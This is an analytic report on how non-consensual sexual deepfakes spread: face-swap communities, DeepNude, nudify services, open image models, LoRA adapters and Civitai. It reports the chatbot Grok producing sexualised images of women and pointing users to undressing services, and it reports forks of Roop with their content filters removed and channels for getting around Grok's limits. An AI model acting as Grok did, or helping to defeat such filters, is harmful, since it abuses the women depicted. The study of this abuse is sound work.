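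The oldest of the 43 papers, from 2001, describes how to match the colours of one picture to those of another, and no reviewer looking for dangerous research would have held it back. Petrov and colleagues list a colour-matching method from 2001, apparently the same one, among those DeepFaceLab uses to blend a new face into a frame.

### What members thought of it

Timmerman and colleagues read 148 threads from the forum's general discussion area and found that members disagreed about whether what they were doing was ethical. A vocal group thought it wrong to make pornography of people without their consent. Others replied that a video isn't violence, that people always resist a new art form, or that members were only doing to videos what others had done to photographs for decades. One said he would be thrilled if somebody found him attractive enough to fake. Another said he made pornography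 because people wanted it, but didn't find it very arousing and was "just in it for the tech and learning".

Every member who commented on fraud or deception opposed it, partly because they feared it would bring stricter laws.

A few members had no interest in pornography. Some worked in film effects or hoped to. When one complained that not everyone there was making porn, the reply was "You are on a porn site dude." They stayed because they expected any other deepfake community to be banned eventually. Timmerman and colleagues recommend that professionals set up properly moderated places to learn the same skills. This is sensible, but it would do more to help members who want to leave the forum than to hinder those who are content there.

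These opinions come from people who chose to post them. When the researchers advertised paid interviews on the forum, more than 250 people viewed the notice, but only one gave an interview.

### The project that refused to help

Widder and colleagues had more success recruiting interviewees from the face-swapping project they chose because its leaders publicly opposed sexual misuse. One leader circulated the invitation, and the 11 people who gave interviews, all men, included developers, moderators and users.

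The most important idea for them was what the free software movement calls Freedom 0, the right to run a program for any purpose. The project used the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Leaders regretted that this left them with so little control over how the software was used. They also thought they could not change the licence, since a new one would need the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. Widder and colleagues point out that one leader who lamented the lack of control had helped choose the licence. One moderator thought that restricting the code would "kill the project", because volunteers would stop contributing.

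Several participants also regarded the program as a neutral tool. One said that nobody blames the paint maker for an offensive painting, and others compared the program to Photoshop. The comparison is partly fair, because face swapping has plenty of harmless uses and the program cannot detect whether the person in a picture has consented. But a tool's design affects who uses it. These developers were trying to make face swapping easy for people who had found it too difficult, so they could hardly claim that design made no difference.

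The leaders believed they couldn't restrict the software, so they withheld their help instead. They gave no advice on pornographic projects and banned people who asked for it. On the project's chat server, even discussing sexual material meant an immediate ban. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one leader said. This was consistent with Freedom 0, which gives users a right to the code but doesn't entitle them to help from volunteers.

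The same leader saw that the refusal was weak because people making pornography wouldn't say so. A question about a blurry face or an error message is the same whatever the video is for. Another leader sometimes learned of pornographic projects from crash reports. He tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him improve the software. The refusal therefore applied only to conversation, and every improvement to the software also reached the people he disapproved of.

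Any protection that came from the difficulty of making a realistic fake was temporary, because the leaders were trying to make the program easier to use and its results more realistic. Some participants still thought the difficulty was a safeguard, and one supposed that the developers kept the program hard to use to deter people with bad intentions.

### Faceswap and DeepFaceLab

Faceswap's developers also publicly rejected sexual misuse. Their manifesto, as it appears in the Packt book excerpt *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, rules out changing anyone's face without consent. They add that they are "very troubled" by the unethical uses people have found for the program.

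DeepFaceLab's developers took a different view, and MrDeepFakes members preferred their program. According to Han and colleagues, members liked that the developers accepted sexual use, but they also praised the program's technical quality, lower hardware requirements and support. One thought it far better than Faceswap at handling objects in front of a face. No one can say how many would have chosen Faceswap if the two policies had been reversed.

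DeepFaceLab and the MrDeepFakes forum depended on each other. Several people credited on the DeepFaceLab paper appeared to be active on the forum, some as staff. For a time, the paper's online record also listed the forum's operator as an author, under a pseudonym. The researcher who had submitted the paper told Vice that the operator had contributed to the project by running a huge forum about it, but had not contributed to the paper.

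Members' needs may have influenced the software too. Petrov and colleagues write that they developed their most efficient tools "according to users' requirements". Their main example handles hands, glasses and other things that cover part of a face. These obstructions were one of the most discussed problems on the forum because pornographic scenes contain many of them, although film artists need such a tool as well.

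Vice asked one of DeepFaceLab's developers why the project still sent people to a pornography forum. He answered that the forum had the most complete guide, which people had built up over years, and that he was being asked to throw it all away. "How people use that tool is not our responsibility," he said. Vice also reported seeing chats in which he solved problems for users who were clearly making non-consensual pornography. He claimed that the project had never been affiliated with pornography, but by his own account the most complete guide to the program was on that forum.

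Han and colleagues conclude that denying technical support is not a viable way to prevent abuse. That is right for a single project with a more permissive rival. It is less certain in general, because their data come from people who found help elsewhere. Someone who asked Faceswap's volunteers for help, was banned and lost interest would not have appeared on MrDeepFakes. Nobody has observed what happens when no capable developer is willing to help.

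The large platforms did little to reward restraint. Google had dropped from its search results the project that Widder and colleagues studied, and GitHub had put the project's page behind a login. The project's leaders wrote their public statement partly in response. They complained that a rival project, whose page linked directly to a pornographic site, had apparently faced no such restrictions.

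### Filters in one-picture programs

Newer programs removed much of the work of gathering data. Seventeen of the 141 repositories Han and colleagues examined held programs that need only a few pictures, and some developers claimed one picture was enough. Forum members found that these programs worked well for simple videos but poorly for complicated ones, which is partly why the trade in commissions survived.

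The best known of these programs was Roop. Its developers advertised it as a one-click face swap and included controls to censor sexual results. Han and colleagues found links to nine forks of Roop on the forum, and the developers of seven had circumvented the controls. One of the seven, Rope, also had a graphical interface. A moderator wrote a guide to Roop and Rope, and the forum's introduction for newcomers linked to it.

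The leaders interviewed by Widder and colleagues had predicted this. Casual users didn't have to find or understand the altered code, because the forum's staff had given it to them with instructions.

Nine of the repositories held programs that needed only a few pictures and that their developers described as safe for work. Forum members had found ways around the filters in three of them. The other six filters may have been harder to defeat, or members may not have thought those programs worth the effort. One of Widder and colleagues' participants said filters are more practical when a company processes pictures on its own server, because users never receive the code.

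### Would someone else have done the work?

Many of the developers believed that nothing they did would make much difference. One said that if their project closed, people would still have several other ways to make a deepfake. Another developer, discussing an apparent attempt to influence an election with their software, said the people behind it would otherwise have used a different program.

This argument is stronger than it may sound. The first code was public, and by the end of 2018 several other programs were based on it. A developer who left a scrupulous project after that would have hindered abusers very little, since they mostly preferred a different program. He would also have weakened a community that banned abusers, and left artists and film students to learn at MrDeepFakes instead. One participant thought withdrawing the code would backfire, because when GitHub removed a program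 popular with music pirates, copies of it had spread widely.

The leaders also saw real benefits in continuing. Amateurs could now do work that only large studios had been able to do, and people who had seen plenty of harmless fakes might be slower to believe a malicious one. Such skepticism could be important against political deception, but it doesn't help the victims of sexual deepfakes.

So a single developer in 2019 could reasonably think that his own departure would change little. But it might still have affected how soon the work was done, and how well. According to Faceswap's README, little happened for a long time after the NVIDIA paper, until one person brought the code together. Someone else would probably have done so eventually. Participants in Widder and colleagues' study conceded that stopping would delay the technology, but didn't think a delay was worth stopping for. Even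 a one-year delay would have spared some people and given legislators and websites more time to prepare.

The quality of the work depended on fairly few people. Most members of MrDeepFakes posted only a handful of times, while a small group wrote the guides and answered the requests. Some jobs were also easier than others for someone else to take over. Removing Roop's controls was apparently quick, and the developers of seven forks managed it. Building a new faceset took much longer, and only 8% of requests for one produced a link to any files, though some of the requests may have been for people who interested no one else. Programs that need only one picture have made many facesets unnecessary, so new research can replace a volunteer's work even when no other volunteer will do it.

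DeepFaceLab's main developer acted as if he would be hard to replace. In GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, a public discussion of a new rule, he reported that the company had told him to remove his links to MrDeepFakes, and objected that they led only to the forum. He wrote that he had spent several years developing an improvement to face replacement, and that because of the policy he would now give it only to "VIP customers". He also warned that researchers who build detectors would suffer if developers like him went underground. That threat only makes sense if other people could not easily produce the same thing. GitHub disabled the DeepFaceLab repository in August 2024.

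One developer stopping is also different from many stopping. Each can truthfully say that the others would carry on, but only as long as the others reason the same way. Widder and colleagues note that halting the technology would take agreement among volunteers, companies and governments with no way to coordinate. A law can change the decision for many developers at once. In February 2024, when members of MrDeepFakes asked about a possible federal ban in the United States, a staff member replied that a ban would finally let him do something else with his life without feeling bad about quitting. He seems to have believed that the forum needed him, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone else would always do the work.

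## How did undressing software become an industry?

In June 2019, an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, which made a fake nude from one photograph in about 30 seconds. At the time, a face-swap video still usually took hours or days of computing. The programmer withdrew DeepNude within days, but other people had already copied it. Less than three weeks after its release, a bot that was probably a copy was running on Telegram, a messaging service. By 2023, dozens of websites were selling the same kind of picture. Such apps, bots and websites are generally called nudify services.

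### DeepNude and pix2pix

*This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* (Cole, 2019), the first report on DeepNude, includes an account from the program's maker. He called himself Alberto and said he had built it on pix2pix, free software from the University of California, Berkeley.

Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, presented pix2pix as an all-purpose way to turn one kind of picture into another. The NVIDIA method behind face swapping did not need matching pictures, but pix2pix learns from pairs, such as a map and an aerial photograph of the same place. Training involves two networks. The generator, G, receives the first picture of a pair, x, and draws its own version of the second. The discriminator, D, receives x together with either the true second picture, y, or the generator's drawing, and estimates the probability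 that it has the true one. Training adjusts D to make this quantity as large as possible:

V = average of log D(x, y) + average of log(1 − D(x, G(x)))

It adjusts G in the opposite direction, while also rewarding it for staying close to the true picture. G therefore tries to minimise

V + λ × average of |y − G(x)|

where λ sets how much closeness counts. Closeness alone gives blurry pictures, because when several answers are plausible, a blend of them all has the smallest average error. The discriminator learns that blurry pictures are fakes, so the generator has to settle on one sharp answer. For undressing, that answer is an invention. A photograph of a clothed woman doesn't record the body underneath, so the program draws one that fits her outline and resembles the bodies in its training pictures.

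Isola and colleagues released their code, and many internet users, a lot of them artists, posted experiments with it. One demonstration was trained on only 400 pictures of building façades, in less than two hours on a single graphics card. Another turned daytime scenes into night, and Alberto said he got his idea when he learned that networks of this type could do that. As a child, he had been fascinated by old magazine advertisements for X-ray glasses. He had also been through failed start-ups and money problems, and wondered whether he could earn something from the program.

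DeepNude appeared about two years and seven months after the pix2pix paper, even though pix2pix's code was public from the start. Some of that time probably went into adapting a general method to a task with no obvious supply of matching pairs of images. The Register guessed in *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) that the training pictures showed women in swimwear and naked in similar poses. Alberto mentioned only nude photographs, more than 10,000 of them, and described several networks that each did part of the job. Researchers in Brazil had already built a program that put clothes on pictures of naked women.

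The pix2pix team called DeepNude's use of their work "quite concerning". Phillip Isola, a member of the team, told Business Insider that doctors, artists and mapmakers had used the method well, and that scientists should discuss reasonable safeguards.

DeepNude worked only on women. When Motherboard gave it a photograph of a man, it replaced his trousers with a vulva, because its networks had been trained on pictures of naked women and could generate nothing else. Alberto said that such pictures were easier to find online and that he hoped to add a male version. But pictures of naked men are not scarce, and he thought the program was ready to sell without a male version, so expected demand probably mattered at least as much as the supply of pictures.

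### Four days on sale

DeepNude first appeared online a few months before its public version was released on 23 June 2019, according to Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator*. The free edition put a large watermark over each picture. The $50 edition added only a stamp reading "FAKE" in one corner, which anyone could crop out.

Motherboard dated its article 26 June and reported the withdrawal the next afternoon. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a study for the company Deeptrace, dates the article to 27 June, and a later Deeptrace report dates the withdrawal to 28 June. Time zones may explain the differences.

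DeepNude's makers reported 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for the month. Ajder and colleagues think most of this activity came in the day after Motherboard's critical article. These self-reported figures show how fast people could get hold of the software, but they are weaker evidence of how many women it harmed, since some users were presumably just curious about a program in the news.

The makers of DeepNude wrote "We don't want to make money this way" when they withdrew it, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. On 19 July they put the app up for sale on a marketplace for online businesses, where an anonymous buyer paid $30,000.

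By then the buyer had plenty of competition. In early July, The Register found hundreds of people sharing cracked copies of the paid edition, some infected with malware. Programmers had fixed bugs and removed the "FAKE" stamp. One chat server for people who wanted the software had more than 20,000 members. The makers had shut off the online storage from which the original program downloaded its trained model, but the copies included the model and kept working. Quartz's *Deepfake videos feature mostly porn according to new study from Deeptrace Labs* reported that some copies apparently remained on GitHub in the autumn despite a ban in July.

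Alberto had defended himself to Motherboard by saying, "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year," an argument the face-swap developers also used. The copiers had his trained model and didn't need to repeat his work, so the speed of the copying is weak evidence for his claim. The pix2pix code had been public for more than two years, and no comparable program seems to have attracted much notice in that time. He may still have been right that one would have appeared by 2020.

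### From a program to a service

Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, studied a Telegram bot that launched on 11 July 2019, 18 days after DeepNude. They think it probably ran an open-source version of the same software, and like the original it worked only on images of women. Users messaged the bot a photograph, and it returned a fake nude. The software ran on the operator's servers, so users needed only a phone.

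The bot was free, but users could pay 100 roubles (about $1.50) for 12 "premium coins" to spend on removing watermarks and skipping the queue. Hosting the software suited this business better than selling it, because customers received only pictures and couldn't pass the program on to others, as DeepNude's buyers could. But the operator had to pay for the computing behind every picture, including the free ones, and so needed a steady supply of paying customers.

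By the end of July 2020, the bot's main channel had 45,615 members. In a poll there, 70% of respondents said they used the bot on private individuals and 16% on celebrities. The poll was voluntary and the question was sensitive, but most of the pictures shared in the channels also seemed to come from social media or private messages. Face-swap videos of the time, which needed many pictures of the target, mostly showed celebrities.

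People had posted about 104,852 pictures in two public channels, and Ajder and colleagues used that number to estimate how many women the bot's users had targeted. News reports have often repeated it as the number of women. Several pictures may show the same woman, but users probably kept many more pictures private, and Ajder and colleagues think the true total is likely much higher.

### How big is the market?

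In *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the research company Graphika, Lakatos (2023) counted visitors to nudify websites in September 2023 and found at least a million users in 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services. He attributed the market's growth mainly to open image models such as Stable Diffusion, which let many more providers make realistic pictures cheaply. This explanation is plausible, but he inferred it without examining the models the services used.

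The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, has since measured the traffic twice, in *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* and *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). The news site Indicator published another count in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025).

| Period | Source | Websites counted | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
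| September 2023 | Lakatos | 34 | More than 24 million unique visitors |
| May 2025 | ISD | 31 | Almost 21 million visits |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 10 | More than 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | ISD | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |

These counts don't form a trend, because the researchers chose different sites and used different units. ISD's ten busiest sites in the winter of 2025–26 averaged about 54 million visits a month, five times Indicator's figure for ten leading sites in October. Traffic is unlikely to have grown that much in a few weeks. Much of the gap is probably because ISD's list also includes face-swap, video and picture-editing tools, which many people may visit for other purposes. The best like-for-like comparison is Indicator's own, in which traffic to its ten sites rose by 4% in six months.

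Estimates of revenue also depend on what researchers include. Ding and colleagues cite Indicator's estimate of more than $36 million for the undressing websites. They also cite $117 million for apps in the Apple and Google stores that can undress people, though some of that may have come from other features.

Prices have fallen considerably since DeepNude. In 2023, a single credit could cost $1.99. ISD now finds some services listing pictures for as little as ten cents each, usually after one to five free ones.

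### How the services are run and sold

For the Indicator investigation *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 of these websites by hand. Judging from the sites' code, Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or helped deliver pages for 62 of them, and visitors could log in to 53 with a Google account. ISD found that 104 of the 181 sites it examined used Cloudflare. These customers can't matter much to companies of that size, but the services would have trouble running without hosting. ISD stresses that it has no reason to think the suppliers know what they are supporting, and that an operator who loses one supplier can quickly move to another.

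The websites also outnumber the businesses behind them. ISD examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups with shared site icons, a sign of common ownership. One operator ran two sites and three promotional accounts, each aimed at customers of a different gender or sexual orientation. Another business had companies registered in England and Belize, one to collect the money and another to provide the service, and its terms of service were under Estonian law.

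Many of the sites show familiar payment logos, but ISD found that card payments often passed through cryptocurrency firms. One site recruited people to accept customers' money in their personal payment accounts and pass it on. It told them they could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

The services make little effort to hide their purpose on their own pages. ISD describes sites illustrated almost entirely with women, with slogans about undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends". *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, reports that Gibson and colleagues audited 20 paid websites and found features ranging from undressing a person to showing her in sexual positions. Some articles recommending the best undressing apps eventually advise readers to use only their own pictures or those of people who have agreed. Two of the 163 sites accessible in Britain checked visitors' ages.

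Advertisements on mainstream platforms are vaguer. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), Graphika's second report on the subject, describes Facebook pages that promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos and sent people to the real site through harmless-looking addresses. Indicator counted more than 25,000 such advertisements on Meta's platforms in 2025.

The services also reward users for bringing in customers. In 2023, all the services Lakatos identified gave users free credits when someone followed their link. He counted 1,280 posts and comments with such links on Reddit and X in 2022 and more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023, a rise of 2,408%. Critical news coverage brought in customers, as it had for DeepNude. A reader who asked under a news story where to find the app could get many replies with links.

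Larger services now offer promoters a share of the revenue from customers they bring in. One claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions at rates of up to 40%. Patane could not verify the claim, but if it is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. He also traced about 45,000 accounts on X, most of them probably automated, that had promoted one service more than 74,000 times since April 2025. The posts he sampled attracted almost no response. Other promoters planted advertisements on university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's, because search engines rank pages on those sites higher.

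### Grok

In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a woman's photograph, tag the chatbot Grok and tell it to put her in a bikini or take her clothes off. No volunteer had to write an interface or a guide. Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and anyone else reading could see it, whereas a nudify service gives the picture to its customer, who may or may not share it.

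ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Grok did not fulfil all of these requests. Ding and colleagues cite a Bloomberg figure of more than 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have taken less than 16 hours to produce as many pictures as the Telegram bot's users had shared publicly in a year. The comparison slightly understates the misuse of the bot, because its users kept an unknown number of pictures private, and its pictures showed women naked, while many of Grok's showed them in bikinis.

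Many of the requests were meant to humiliate. In some threads, users made increasingly vulgar demands about the same woman. A few asked Grok to add Jeffrey Epstein to the background, and one wanted a woman in a niqab. ISD concludes that power and control motivated users more fundamentally than sexual gratification. Looking only at public posts probably overstates this somewhat, because people who want a picture only for themselves have less reason to ask publicly.

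X introduced a leaky paywall on 9 January 2026, and further safeguards against undressing followed on 14 January. Grok seems to have stopped producing undressed pictures in replies by February, but users still posted more than 33,000 requests that month and more than 15,000 in March. Most of the requests ISD counted were made before 12 January, so requests had peaked before the second set of limits. Press attention peaked at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in requests was due to the paywall. In late March, ISD could still find sexualised pictures on X that Grok had made in December.

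In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes, according to Ding and colleagues.

Grok also sent people to the nudify services. Patane found users asking it which app had made a particular picture, or which was best, and Grok answered with names and links. When a British government account announced a ban on such services, one user asked Grok which websites the ban might affect.

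### What was left for hobbyists to do

Once a company offers undressing through a website or chatbot, its customers no longer need a forum to teach them how to do it. In ISD's data on the ten busiest sites, 52.5% of visits were direct, 25% came from unpaid search results, and 3.6% came from social media, mostly YouTube, X and Reddit. Earlier researchers had described specialist communities as the way people found these tools. The figures probably understate the part that communities still play, since some direct visitors may have typed an address they saw in a private chat. But most customers evidently don't arrive through links on hobbyist forums.

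Some people promoted the services in those communities to earn credits. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked mentions of nudify apps in six Reddit groups devoted to sexual AI pictures. One app dominated until October 2025, when its operator reserved the right to end its rewards and remove users' credits. Mentions then fell sharply, and most later ones were complaints about lost credits.

Hobbyists did more for people who wanted something that companies blocked or charged for. According to a report by the news site 404 Media, cited by Ding and colleagues, thousands of people belonged to a Telegram channel for getting around Grok's restrictions. On 4chan, users post a woman's photograph and ask for a fake, and volunteers make it for free. Grateful users call the volunteers "wizards". Some volunteers say they do it for the praise, although others advertise paid work. 4chan users link mainly to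 guides and open-source software. Many links in the Telegram channels ISD examined also lead to such material, while X users more often link to commercial sites.

Hobbyists may still supply part of what the companies sell. Volunteers made copies of DeepNude, and the Telegram bot probably ran on one of those copies. If Lakatos is right that the later websites depend on open image models, some of those sites may be charging for models that volunteers adapted and gave away.

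## How did open image models make anyone a possible target?

By 2019, DeepNude could make a fake nude from a photograph of almost any woman, but it couldn't change her pose or surroundings. The image models of 2022 could draw nearly anything a user described, and volunteers soon had a way to train one of them, Stable Diffusion, to depict a particular person. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released four months before Stable Diffusion and kept on its own servers. Comparing how people used the two models provides some of the best evidence on whether releasing a model's weights leads to more abuse.

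### How a diffusion model draws

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program mixes a picture x with random noise ε:

z = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

z is a slightly grainy picture when a is close to 1 and almost pure noise when a is close to 0. A network, N, receives z, the value of a and a written description of the picture, and estimates the noise, ε. Training adjusts N to minimize the average of |ε − N(z, a, description)|². To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and a user's description, then repeatedly removes a little of the noise that N estimates until a clear picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, a latent code like the ones in face swapping, which saves enough computing for the model to run on a good home graphics card.

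### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues regard DALL-E 2 as the start of the modern period because it could reliably turn a short description into a roughly photorealistic picture. Stable Diffusion soon gave much the same ability to anyone with a suitable computer. The companies behind the two models took very different precautions against sexual misuse.

| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 |
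|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2022 | August 2022 |
| Access | OpenAI's servers, with a registered account | Weights that anyone could download |
| Training data | OpenAI reported filtering out sexual material | Included a substantial amount of sexual material |
| Requests | OpenAI blocked explicit words and celebrities' names | Users typed requests into a program on their own computers |
| Finished pictures | OpenAI filtered them on its servers | The download included a filter that users could switch off |
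| After release | OpenAI could suspend accounts and update its safeguards | Stability AI could not change copies people already had |

Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone has successfully used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people, although researchers did get some sexual pictures past its safeguards. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion, however, became effective tools for this kind of abuse. Stability AI had tested its model with users before releasing it but reported no tests for this risk.

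The table shows why the comparison can't isolate the effect of open weights. OpenAI also filtered its training data, and filtering seems to matter separately. When Stability AI trained a later version of Stable Diffusion on filtered data, that version attracted far less sexual use, even though its weights were also open. A company that keeps its model closed can block requests and suspend users, but it has to choose to do so. Grok's image model was closed, yet its users made as many as 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour in January 2026. xAI had deliberately allowed Grok to make sexual videos.

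Another difficulty is that the two models were available at the same time. From August 2022, anyone who wanted to make sexual pictures could use Stable Diffusion for free and had little reason to try to get around OpenAI's filters. Stable Diffusion's availability may therefore partly explain DALL-E 2's good record. If every capable image model had been closed, more people would have tried to get around the filters, and some would presumably have succeeded.

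The absence of evidence also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI has the records of what its users requested, while outsiders can see only what users chose to post. People who abuse open models often share their altered models publicly, which makes their activity easier to count. A few hundred discreet abusers of DALL-E 2 could easily have escaped notice, but tens of thousands probably couldn't, because people who find a way past a restriction tend to tell others. Members of MrDeepFakes, for example, were posting ways around Google's ban on training deepfakes within about a month. The finding is therefore fairly good evidence that DALL-E 2 was not misused on the scale that Stable Diffusion was, but it doesn't rule out smaller-scale misuse.

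Open weights most clearly affected what users could add to a model. Stability AI's first release was not especially good at depicting a specific private person, and early misuse mostly targeted celebrities. To depict private people better, users had to change the model itself, which required its weights.

### Teaching a model one person's appearance

A model can draw a famous actress on request because its training data included many pictures of her with her name attached. It hasn't learned to connect the name of someone who isn't famous with that person's appearance. DreamBooth, the technique that needs only three to five pictures, lets a user add this kind of connection. The user picks a word the model doesn't already associate with anything and fine-tunes the model on pictures of the person together with that word. Afterwards the word works like a celebrity's name, and the user can include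 it in a description of any scene.

With so few pictures, the model may start giving everyone the same face. DreamBooth reduces this risk by mixing in pictures of other people that the model generated before fine-tuning, so that it relearns what people in general look like while it learns the new person.

Face-swap programs needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target because their networks started out having learned little or nothing about faces. A large image model has already learned from millions of pictures how faces look from every side and in different light. It only needs to learn what is distinctive about the target's face and can fill in the rest plausibly. Most of the work of collecting data had therefore moved from the person making the fake to the company that trained the model.

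DreamBooth in its original form changes the whole model, so the result is a new copy that takes up as much space as the first, usually several gigabytes. An adapter avoids this. Researchers introduced the technique, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, in 2021 as a cheaper way to fine-tune language models. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights, called matrices. Instead of altering a matrix W, the user leaves it as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

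new matrix = W + BA

Suppose W has 768 rows and 768 columns. If the adapter's rank is 8, then B has 768 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 768 columns. The numbers of parameters are

W: 768 × 768 = 589,824

B and A together: (768 × 8) + (8 × 768) = 12,288

The adapter is therefore about 2% of the size of the matrix it changes. The product BA has as many entries as W, but each of its rows is a mixture of the same eight rows, which limits how it can change the model. This would be a serious problem when teaching a model to draw from scratch, but it matters much less when the model can already draw people and only needs to learn what one more person looks like.

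Training an adapter takes less memory than fine-tuning the whole model, because the program adjusts only B and A. Adapters also take up less storage, which did more to make sharing easier. At 2% of the original size, an adapter for a four-gigabyte model takes up about 80 megabytes. Models of a thousand different people would take up about four terabytes as full copies, but only about 80 gigabytes as adapters with a single copy of the main model. A website could afford to host tens of thousands of adapters for free, and a user could download each one in seconds.

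An adapter also takes less work to use than the facesets that members of MrDeepFakes exchanged. A person who downloaded a faceset still had to train a face-swap model on it, often for a day or more. The uploader of an adapter has already done the training, so everyone else can start making pictures immediately.

### Civitai and its models of real people

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) uses the term "model marketplaces" for sites where users upload AI models for others to download, try out or build on. These sites can themselves make models much easier to use. In the summer of 2022, a YouTuber uploaded to Hugging Face a chatbot he had trained on posts from 4chan, and visitors could download it with one click or talk to it on the site. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested that the model could stay if its maker added warnings and turned off the features that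 made it so easy to use, but staff later decided to block all access. The company had no content policy for such a case, although it was already offering models uploaded by strangers to people who couldn't have run them on their own.

Civitai, a marketplace mainly for image models, opened in November 2022, three months after the release of Stable Diffusion. It became the most prominent host of models for sexual pictures. Users could train adapters through its site, so even people without a powerful graphics card could make one. By the company's own count, users trained 446,000 adapters this way in 2024.

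To count the models that depicted real people, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected Civitai's records for every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". It found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were adapters. Roughly 200 models of identifiable people on Hugging Face brought the total to almost 35,000. The first had appeared in the month Civitai opened.

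Nearly all the targets were women. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 showed a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Nearly half depicted people who worked in film or television, 25 depicted musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. The three researchers also labelled a separate sample of more than 15,000 models by hand, using names and descriptions. About 2,080 of these depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women.

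The 100 most popular models accounted for only about a tenth of all downloads. Some of the others must have depicted the same celebrities, but the spread suggests that users wanted models of far more than a few famous people. More than a thousand models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

As on MrDeepFakes, a small group uploaded many of the models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 models, while about half of the accounts had uploaded just one. The uploaders can't have done it for the tips, which totaled about $1,500 across all the models, enough to buy 17 face-swap videos at the average price advertised on MrDeepFakes.

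It is harder to tell how many people used the models for sexual pictures. Hawkins and colleagues looked for stated intent and found the tag "sexy" on 14.5% of the models, but "nude" on only 77 and "nsfw" (not safe for work) on 46. These figures probably greatly understate sexual use. Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly prohibit models of them, so uploaders had a reason not to mention sexual purposes. An adapter that reproduces a woman's face can also look innocent, because the main model supplies everything else in the picture. A few uploaders were open about it, and one wrote that his model tended towards explicit results because he had trained it on explicit pictures.

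Some downloads were surely harmless, and many people probably downloaded a model and hardly used it. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, so they couldn't check what the models produced. Their count measures how easily people could get a ready-made model of somebody else. They also counted any model of an identifiable person as a deepfake model, whether or not its purpose was sexual.

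Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer image model with open weights. In December, users uploaded almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models, and 44.3% of that month's Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux caused the jump, because it drew better pictures and took few resources to adapt. The timing fits, but users had been making many adapters for Stable Diffusion well before then, so Flux probably sped up an established practice.

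This evidence cannot show how often people used adapters against someone they knew. A man who trains an adapter on pictures of a colleague has good reason not to publish it, so a public website is a poor place to look for such cases. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count models that people kept on their own computers or shared privately. Tutorials describe training an adapter with about 20 pictures in as little as 15 minutes, and many people have that many pictures of themselves online.

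Kamachee and colleagues argue that personalisation put almost anyone at risk. They cite an estimate by ActiveFence, a company that tracks online abuse, that discussion threads about making sexual fakes of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. That increase is hard to interpret without the number of threads at the start. They are right about what the technology could do, but they leave out the earlier undressing software. In 2020, most of the Telegram bot's users who answered its poll already said they used it on private individuals. Personalisation let an abuser put such a person in any scene, repeatedly and with a consistent likeness. But a nudify service was still easier for someone who only wanted one fake nude, and those services probably continued to do more harm to private victims than adapters that individuals trained.

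Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but by then a similar trade was growing around video.

### The same pattern with video models

By 2025, people could download open models that generated short, realistic videos. Kamachee and colleagues identified ten popular families of these models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. They counted search results for each family in sexual and non-sexual material on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. The table gives their figures for the four families that they consider disproportionately popular for sexual content. Each cell shows the family's share of the non-sexual results, followed by its share of the sexual ones.

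| What they counted | Wan 2.x | Stable Video Diffusion | HunyuanVideo | LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in six Reddit groups | 15.8% / 40.1% | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.7% / 6.0% | 10.9% / 0.5% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41.2% / 62.0% | 8.8% / 7.8% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 2.5% / 5.9% |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% / 94.1% | No figure | 3.3% / 4.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |

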